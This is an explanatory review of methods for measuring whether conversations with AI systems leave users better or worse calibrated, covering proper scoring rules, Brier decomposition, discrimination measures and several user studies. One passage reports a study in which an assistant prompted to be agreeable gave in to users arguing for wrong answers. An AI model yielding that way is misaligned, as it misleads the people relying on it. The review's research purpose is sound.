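# Measuring whether AI conversations leave users better or worse calibrated over time

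## What it means for a person to be well calibrated, and how it is scored

A person is well calibrated when their confidence in their beliefs matches how often those beliefs are right. For example, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. Meteorologists and psychologists have studied calibration for decades. The concept can now also be applied to conversations with AI systems, which can change both what a person believes and how sure they are of it.

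Developers mostly evaluate AI systems by the quality of their answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored by the share a model gets right. A satisfaction survey measures how much people liked the exchange. Neither measures what users believe after the conversation.

A model's answers can differ a lot from the answers its users end up with. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from the widely used MMLU benchmark. They put each question to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b 50 times, and also had people work out the answers in conversation with one of the models, collecting 7,336 conversations. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. They calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had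 come from the same distribution. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. Among people using the models, the gap shrank to 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 for those who first tried the question themselves.

Much of the loss happened during the conversation. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o alone answered correctly all 50 times but that a user of GPT-4o got wrong. The model gave that user the right answer in only 36% of these cases, and most of the users did not ask a near-exact version of the question. Both models are old now, so the size of the gaps is probably out of date. In *ChatBench*, participants stated their confidence only before attempting each question, so nobody can check whether they were too sure of the answers they submitted.

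User approval is no better a guide. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions and tested each version on questions where the user kept arguing for a different answer. The version told to put accuracy above agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the most agreeable version. Yet people who discussed policy topics with these assistants rated the accurate one as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They were also more likely to end up less confident in their opinions than people who used the model without special instructions. The study cannot show whether that drop in confidence left them better or worse calibrated, because a question such as whether a four-day week should become the standard has no answer key.

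### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Measuring calibration requires questions with known answers. A typical question, from the psychology report *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, is whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. The person picks an answer and then states the probability that it is correct, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

A single answer reveals almost nothing about a person's calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) points out that someone who gives a claim a 70% chance and then learns that it is false has not necessarily judged badly, but someone who gives 70% to 10,000 claims, of which only 25 are true, certainly has. Researchers therefore collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and compare the confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right. A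 plot of that share against confidence is called a calibration curve, and for a perfectly calibrated person it lies on the diagonal.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of answers that are correct, when the difference is positive. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), AI models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. As questions get harder, accuracy falls more than confidence does, so overconfidence rises in both people and models. A person who took a hard test in January and an easy one in March would therefore seem to have become less overconfident, even if they hadn't changed.

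Overconfidence is also an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If someone says they are 90% confident on half the questions and 60% confident on the other half, and gets 75% right in both halves, their average confidence equals their accuracy. Their overconfidence is therefore zero, even though their confidence was 15 points too high on one half and 15 points too low on the other.

Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a common measure of it, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 0.778 on one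 multiple-choice test but was still overconfident.

That combination is possible because calibration and discrimination are separate properties, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) stresses. Someone who says 99% whenever they are right and 90% whenever they are wrong, and who is wrong half the time, discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated. Someone who says 65% to every question and gets 65% of them right is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert add that a statistician can correct poor calibration after the fact, but not poor discrimination. If a friend's "90%" reliably means 70%, a listener can learn to adjust for it, but no adjustment can recover a distinction the friend never made.

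### Three things a user can be calibrated about

When an AI is involved, a claim that a person is well calibrated has to specify which beliefs it covers, because the person holds beliefs about at least three things. The first is the world, such as how likely it is that the Suez Canal is longer than the Panama Canal. The second is their own ability, meaning how likely they would be to get such a question right without help. The third is the AI's reliability, meaning how often it is right about questions of this kind. Researchers have to check each belief against a different fact. A user may be justified in being 95% sure of an answer that a good model has just supplied, but badly mistaken in thinking that they would have known it anyway.

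*Learning to Trust* (2026) is an experiment on beliefs about the AI. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's prediction of which colour was most common, with a confidence score. The researchers made that score too high for some participants and too low for others. In the hardest condition they reversed it, so that higher confidence went with lower accuracy. In every condition participants got better at using the score over the trials. They had learned to interpret this particular adviser, which is useful, but this does not show that they could judge dots any better without it. Similarly, the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards an adviser's, does not measure whether the person's final confidence is justified.

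### Scoring a stated probability

Let p be the probability that a person states, and let y be 1 if their answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score for that answer is

(p − y)²

and a person's overall Brier score is the average across all their answers. Zero is perfect and lower is better. A person who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. A person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

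The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, announcing something other than what they thought would happen because it earned better marks. (The original version adds up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double today's figure.)

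A scoring rule that removes this temptation is a proper scoring rule: reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines of algebra. Suppose a person believes that their answer has probability q of being right, and states p. Their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The q(1 − q) part does not depend on what the person says. The other part, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any misstatement worsens the expected score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls the rule strictly proper for this reason.

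Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If people were scored by the plain distance between p and y, without squaring it, a person who is 70% sure would expect a better (lower) score from claiming to be certain (0.30) than from saying 70% (0.42). Under the Brier score, saying 70% has the better expected score, 0.21 compared with 0.30. A study that paid participants by plain distance would therefore reward exaggeration and then count it as overconfidence.

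The logarithmic score, the other widely used proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what actually happened. For an answer given with confidence p, the score is −ln(p) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. Lower is again better. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. A wrong answer scores 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinity at 100%, whereas the Brier score for one answer never exceeds 1. This makes the logarithmic score sensitive to the errors that matter most in a study of overconfidence, but awkward to use with ordinary people, many of whom will say "100%" and occasionally be wrong.

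### Splitting the score into its parts

A good Brier score can come from knowing a lot or from being realistic about knowing little. In 1973 the meteorologist A. H. Murphy showed how to separate the contributions:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are calculated from answers grouped by stated confidence. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence stated in each group and the share of that group that is right. It is called reliability in the scoring literature, even though a higher value is worse. Resolution, the literature's name for discrimination, is the average squared gap between the share right in each group and the share right overall. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong.

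The derivation reuses the algebra above. In a group of answers given with confidence p, where a share o is right, the average squared error is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging the first term over the groups gives calibration error. Averaging the second gives uncertainty minus resolution, by the law of total variance. Hebling Vieira (2026) sets out both steps in full in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*. The logarithmic score has its own version of this decomposition, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to proper scores in general.

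Siegert gives a more intuitive reading in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Calibration error is how much a person's score would improve if each confidence they stated were replaced with the share of answers they got right at that level. Resolution is how much better these corrected confidences would score than stating the person's overall share of correct answers on every question.

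The meaning of the uncertainty term depends on the task. For rain forecasts, it reflects how often it rained, which the forecaster doesn't control. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling the term "knowledge" when people choose between two answers and then rate their confidence in their choice, because it then reflects how good they are at picking the right answer.

Suppose a person answers 100 questions before using an AI. They say they are 90% confident on 50 of them and get 35 right, then say they are 60% confident on the other 50 and get 30 right. With an AI's help, they then answer 100 equally hard questions, say they are 95% confident on every one, and get 80 right.

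Before AI use, the 90% group has 35 squared errors of 0.01 and 15 of 0.81, which add up to 12.5. The 60% group has 30 of 0.16 and 20 of 0.36, which add up to 12. The total of 24.5, divided by 100 answers, gives a Brier score of 0.245. The person was right 70% of the time in the 90% group and 60% of the time in the 60% group. Only the 90% group, which is half the answers, adds calibration error, which comes to 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.02. Each group's accuracy is 5 points from the overall accuracy of 65%, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

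With the AI, 80 of the squared errors are 0.0025 and 20 are 0.9025, which average to a Brier score of 0.1825. There is now only one confidence group, so resolution is zero. Calibration error is (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225, and uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| | Before AI use | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 65% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 75% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 15 points |
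| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.245 | 0.1825 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2275 | 0.16 |

The total score improved by 0.0625, entirely because the person got more answers right. Their calibration got worse, and their discrimination, already weak, fell to zero. A study would show a clear benefit if it reported only the Brier score, but would show harm and miss the 15 extra correct answers if it reported only overconfidence.

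The loss of discrimination can matter in practice even though 0.0025 looks negligible. Suppose this person looks up every answer they are less than 70% sure of, and always finds the correct one. Before using the AI, they would check 50 answers, fix 20 mistakes and miss 15. With the AI, they would check nothing and miss 20. Avoiding 50 lookups may well be worth five more mistakes, but the person would not know that they were checking less and missing more.

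The choice of scoring rule affects how bad the decline in calibration looks. The overall logarithmic score also improves in this example, from 0.72 to 0.64, but its calibration part nearly doubles, from 0.077 to 0.140. The calibration part of the Brier score rises by only an eighth, because the Brier score penalizes the 20 wrong answers given at 95% confidence less heavily.

Researchers who evaluate AI forecasters already report more than a total score. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, report calibration alongside the Brier score, arguing that a single metric misses part of forecast quality. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use Murphy's split because different ways of organising a team of AI agents can produce the same total from different component scores. The case for reporting more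 than a total is at least as strong when the forecasters are people.

Calibration error is squared, so it is the same for a person who is 10 points too confident and one who is 10 points too cautious. A study therefore also needs the signed overconfidence figure. Resolution does not show direction either. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a predictor that is certain and wrong every time, which achieves the maximum possible resolution. AUC avoids this problem, because that predictor would score 0.

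A study needs enough answers at each level of confidence, because the share right in a group of only a few answers is mostly noise. People can state any number from 0 to 100, so researchers usually sort answers into bins, but Siegert warns that the parts of the Brier score then no longer add up exactly to the score of the original answers. Researchers can also pool answers from many people who each answer a handful of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues caution that pooling can hide individual differences, and that a few trick questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can then distort the whole result.

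### What "over time" requires

The 100-question example compares a person's performance with and without an AI, but doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Suppose the AI is unavailable the following week and the person's accuracy falls back to 65%. If their confidence falls back too, little has changed. If they have become used to being sure and still say 95%, they are overconfident by 30 points and their Brier score is 0.3175, worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% for every question.

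Telling these outcomes apart requires an unassisted test, in which people answer questions without the AI, so that the score reflects what they can do and judge alone. Researchers also need to ask the same people for answers and confidence on several dates, with new questions of equal difficulty each time. A single later test cannot distinguish a lasting change from one that is already fading, and the effect of AI use on a same-day test is a different quantity from its effect a month later. Finally, a study needs a comparison group randomly assigned to something other than the AI being tested, such as no AI, web search or practice alone. People get better at tests by taking them, and without a comparison group researchers could mistake that improvement for an effect of the AI.

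In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first judged 100 images with feedback on the truth, then another 100 with an AI's prediction appearing after each judgment, and then took an unassisted test. To encourage honest answers on the test, the researchers set each person's chance of a $4 bonus at one minus their Brier score. All participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only a verdict, without a probability.

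Accuracy rose by between 2.6 and 3.8 points in all three groups, with no evidence of a difference between them. If the researchers had tested only the group shown cautious probabilities, they could easily have credited that display with the gain. Participants' calibration error about the cells improved only in that group, from 0.063 to 0.041. It did not improve in the group whose display was best calibrated about the AI. The participants shown cautious probabilities had started out giving far too many extreme answers, as the others had, and they became more cautious in general. They did not learn which cells called for more caution, and their discrimination improved no more than that of the other groups.

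All three groups saw the AI's predictions in some form, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice on accuracy from the effect of seeing any AI. The experiment took participants under an hour on average, and nobody tested them again on a later day, so it is unknown whether their new caution lasted even a day.

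## How well people judge whether an AI's answer is right

Someone who asks a chatbot a question they can't answer themselves has to decide how far to believe the reply, often with only its text to go on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) measured how well people do this. The study compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, and checked both against whether the answers were correct.

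### How the experiment worked

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. To measure how confident GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 were on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the researchers took the probabilities of the replies A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. They used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Trivia questions with short answers have no letters to choose from, so the researchers had a small version of GPT-4o answer each question, then asked it whether its answer was true or false. They used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

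Participants did not see these figures. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and stated the probability that the answer was correct. They then chose their own answer if the question was multiple-choice. For trivia questions, they gave only the probability, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

Most participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Their ratings therefore mostly reflect how convincing they found the text. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers' prompt told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, so even a doubtful answer came with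 an argument for it.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers by confidence, as they do for the calibration part of the Brier score, and then averaging the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of the squared gaps. An error of 0.26 means that confidence differed from accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's AUC. Both gaps compare how well people and the model predict whether the model's answer is right.

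| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration gap | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.188 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models were much better than chance. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had nearly the same calibration error (0.289) as those who rated it lower (0.292), and there was no evidence that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

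The small calibration gap for GPT-4o is misleading because expected calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The model was somewhat underconfident in its trivia answers, while people were often overconfident in them. On a measure that counts only overconfidence, people scored 0.084 and the model 0.008. The discrimination gap was also widest for GPT-4o.

The size of the calibration gap also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included a much larger share of difficult questions than a random sample would have. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions that participants saw, but on 85% of the 5,000 in the original pool. Someone who knew from experience that the model gets 85% of such questions right, and said 85% every time, would be perfectly calibrated on the full pool but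 22 points overconfident in the experiment. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore have been a reasonable estimate for a more typical set of questions. The discrimination result is less open to this objection, because AUC depends on the order of a person's ratings, not their overall level.

Participants received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to think hard about their estimates. Each person also gave too few ratings to calculate individual calibration errors, so the researchers pooled everyone's ratings, which can hide differences between individuals.

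### Longer explanations and more cautious wording

In a second experiment, 179 people rated answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three formats (a long explanation, a short explanation, or a bare statement with no reasons). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements had about 9.

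People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

The length of an explanation may matter less for what people do. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with an AI's help and, in one phase, knew something relevant that the AI did not. In that phase, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Agreement rose when reasoning was shown but barely changed with its length. These figures measure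 only agreement, so a longer explanation could still make people surer of a choice without changing it.

For all three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, the wording of an answer strongly affected people's confidence in it. People were least confident when the model wrote that it was not sure and most confident when it wrote that it was sure. The researchers had spread the styles evenly across questions, so "I am not sure" appeared as often on answers in which the model had high confidence as on the others. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings where it already did. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" ratings when the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, and "sure" ratings when it was above 0.75.

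In these matched ratings, people's calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM2, and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o. Their AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Results were similar in another experiment, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrote their default explanations in less formulaic language.

This is a simulation, since no participant used an assistant whose wording tracked its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, a little over half the improvement from the best cut-offs. A real assistant whose wording tracked its confidence might do better than the simulation, because people can learn an adviser's reliability over repeated use, but they might also discount the wording.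 In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants relied less on the uncertainty an AI displayed because it did not always match the quality of the answers.

Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. People were better able to tell which answers were doubtful, but they had no better answers to replace them with. Knowing which answers to doubt is still useful to anyone who can look things up.

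Even perfect wording can convey only the model's confidence, which is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews results across methods, models and tasks and finds that AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also discard more than half of the correct ones.

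### From the AI's answer to the user's own belief

While an AI's answer is on the screen, a person's confidence in it nearly matches what they believe about the subject. Later, the two can differ, for example if the person remembers the answer but forgets their doubt about it. A person could also judge the AI's answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated about everything they never asked it. Steyvers and colleagues tested each participant in a single session, so their results cannot show whether either of these happens.

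Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured beliefs about the claims themselves. Their 304 participants stated how likely each of 12 factual claims was to be true, before and after reading an AI response. They also stated how much they agreed with 12 opinions, again before and after a response. The researchers recorded whether people switched sides and how far they moved towards the AI's position. For example, someone who goes from 60% to 30% on a claim that the AI rejects has switched sides and moved 30 points towards the AI's position.

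The responses varied in detail (the number of facts, statistics and citations) and tone (hedged, neutral or emphatic). Detailed responses moved people about 4 points further towards the AI's position and made them more likely to switch sides. Compared with hedged responses, neutral ones moved people about 6 points further and emphatic ones about 3 points further. Of the tones, only neutral made switching sides significantly more likely.

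The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. The share of judgments on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Because none of these answers were wrong, the experiment cannot show whether detail helps people recognise the truth or would have made them believe a falsehood just as readily. It does show a drawback of cautious wording. In 19.3% of all trials, including those about opinions, people moved away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misread which side it was on. Hedged responses were a third of the total but accounted for 39% of these cases. Hedging improves calibration only if the AI hedges mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

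In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. They could revise their answer and their confidence after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

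| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but not more confident. Their confidence then rose after they saw an explanation, though their accuracy did not. A rating of 3.81 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the explanation made the students overconfident. If they were overconfident at the start, seeing the AI's answer brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, and the explanation widened the gap again slightly. Everyone also saw the explanation last, so a third look at the puzzle might have raised their confidence by itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared separate groups and found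 no effect of explanations on people's confidence in their decisions. On a 7-point scale, average confidence was 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation and 5.78 with none.

Explanations can also help. In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the advice was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right. The explanation group corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for the other group. Explanations may have helped here because readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question more easily than against a visual pattern. But the two experiments also used different models, so comparing them cannot establish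 the cause.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the Steyvers test on current models. The closest study is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which used DeepSeek R1, no longer a recent model. Participants judged four right and four wrong answers to hard science and mathematics problems, earning $0.25 for each correct judgment. Those who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, participants accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, they accepted 68% and 47%.

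Arguments on both sides look like the best option, but each group had only 25 people, so a difference of 7 points in accepting wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The groups judged between 54% and 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so people still found it hard to spot wrong answers. These were yes-or-no judgments, so they don't provide a calibration gap.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a 5-point accuracy scale, its 599 participants rated true answers about 0.8 points higher than false ones. But the researchers had told the models to write the false answers, and mistakes that models make on their own may be harder to notice.

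*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Newer models therefore do not necessarily give users better calibrated confidence to rely on. If models become more accurate, people's calibration error could still shrink even if their judgment does not improve. Someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong, and gives every answer a 95% chance of being right, is 32 points overconfident about a model that is right 63% of the time but perfectly calibrated about one that is right 95% of the time.

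## Trials that scored people's confidence with and without an AI assistant

Three experiments asked people to answer questions with the help of an AI assistant, rather than to rate the assistant's answers. They scored people's final answers and compared the scores with those of people who had a weaker assistant, web search or no help. Only two recorded how confident people were in their answers.

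### A forecasting trial with no measure of confidence

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people forecast six numbers, including the rouble's exchange rate against the dollar and how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. People made their forecasts in November 2023, more than five weeks before anyone could know the answers. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, with instructions to follow the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The second was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The third, given to the control group, was an older and weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

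The error on each question was the distance between the forecast and the true figure. The researchers trimmed the most extreme errors and divided the rest by the spread of the control group's errors on the same question, so that questions in different units, such as dollars and migrants, could count equally. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the overconfident one (28% lower).

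The overconfident assistant helped as much as the careful one, which is odd because the careful one's own forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions. A single question seems to explain this. It asked about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the Bitcoin network's computing power. The hash rate is an enormous number, and many people apparently confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher among users of the overconfident assistant, which happened to put them closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one. Both assistants beat the control model in both analyses.

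None of this bears on calibration, because participants gave a single number for each question and never said how sure they were. Plain distance from the truth is a bad score for stated probabilities, but it is reasonable for a quantity such as an exchange rate, because a person does best by giving the figure they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. But two people can give the same figure when one is nearly certain and the other has almost no idea. Schoenegger and colleagues calculated Brier scores only for three probability questions that participants answered before the main task, and used the scores only to rank participants by skill.

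The trial therefore can't show whether an overconfident assistant makes its users overconfident, although it had the right groups to test this. The researchers could have asked each person for a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, then counted how often it did. The careful assistant was instructed to give such ranges. The trial also had no group without AI, and its models are now three years old.

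### Confidence with AI and with web search

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions either with access to several AI models or with web search and no AI. Ten people alternated between the two conditions over two months, and another 47 worked in only one, usually on a single task. Participants rated their confidence at intervals as they worked, and AI users were more confident at every point.

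Both groups were substantially overconfident. When people said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 0.45 out of 1 with AI and about 0.35 without. At every confidence level above 40%, people with AI scored higher than people without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI users were better calibrated.

That is true of answers given with the same confidence, but AI users could still have been more overconfident overall. They gave higher ratings in general, and a calibration curve doesn't show how many answers were given at each confidence level. Suppose people with web search said 100% on a fifth of their answers, and AI users did so on three fifths. Those answers alone would add 13 points to the web search group's average overconfidence (0.2 × 65) and 33 points to the AI group's (0.6 × 55).

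The sample is also a weak basis for a curve. Ten people answered questions repeatedly while most of the others did one task each, so a few people's habits could shape the pooled result.

### Actual and estimated scores on a reasoning test

The most direct comparison comes from Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, since published in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. In the preprint's first experiment, 246 people solved 20 LSAT logical reasoning problems with GPT-4o open beside the questions, and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. On average they got 12.98 right and estimated 16.50.

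This experiment had no comparison group of its own, so the researchers used data from an earlier study in which 3,543 people solved the same problems without AI and scored 9.45 on average. In a statistical model of both datasets, the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with AI. But the earlier study worded the question about people's scores slightly differently and recruited its participants separately.

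In the second experiment, the researchers added a group without AI and promised every participant a small bonus for accurately estimating their own score.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
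| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with AI got 3.6 more problems right than people without it, and both groups overestimated their scores by almost exactly the same amount. In the same statistical model, the tendency to overestimate no longer differed clearly between the groups and was, if anything, slightly weaker with AI.

Accounts of the study have often missed this. Aalto University, the lead researchers' university, headlined its announcement *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but people overestimated their performance just as much without AI. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) writes that the gap between actual and estimated scores widens with AI. The first experiment supports this, but the second, which has the better comparison, does not.

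Overestimates of the same size can have different causes. In the first experiment, AI users thought that the AI alone would have solved about 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They thought that they would have solved 11.6 without it, only about 2 more than people without AI solved in either dataset. AI users may therefore have overestimated their scores mainly because they overestimated the AI, while people working alone could only have misjudged themselves. The cause would matter for how well AI users judge their scores once the AI is gone, but none of them took the test without it.

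In both experiments, people who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20).

### Why low scorers seem to overrate themselves

Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly on a test overestimate their results the most. They report that it disappears when people use AI. That result is hard to interpret because part of the effect is a statistical artefact.

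Suppose everyone taking a 20-question test has the same ability, gets 65% of such questions right in the long run, and correctly expects to score 13. Their actual scores will still vary by luck. The lowest-scoring quarter will average about 10.3 and seem to overrate themselves by 2.7 questions. The highest-scoring quarter will average about 15.7 and seem to underrate themselves by the same amount. Yet everyone in this example judges their own ability equally well. The maximum score adds to the effect, because someone who scores 20 out of 20 cannot overestimate their score.

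The researchers knew about this problem and used a statistical model to try to separate skill from noise. They found the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern without AI and no clear sign of it with AI. But the AI also made people's scores much more alike. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. That left little difference in skill for people's estimates to reflect. The researchers accept that AI may have made participants equally skilled and equally unaware of how they had done, which would not mean it had improved their self-assessment.

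A cleaner test would use half of the questions to sort people into low and high scorers and the other half to measure how much they overestimate their scores, because luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second.

### Hard questions and apparent overconfidence

The ratings that people gave after each problem seem to tell a different story from their estimates at the end. Weighting the average confidence in right and wrong answers by how common each was gives an overall confidence of roughly 85% with AI and 75% without. Accuracy was 67% and 49%. On this measure AI users were overconfident by about 18 points and the others by about 27. (The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so reading it as a percentage is only an approximation.)

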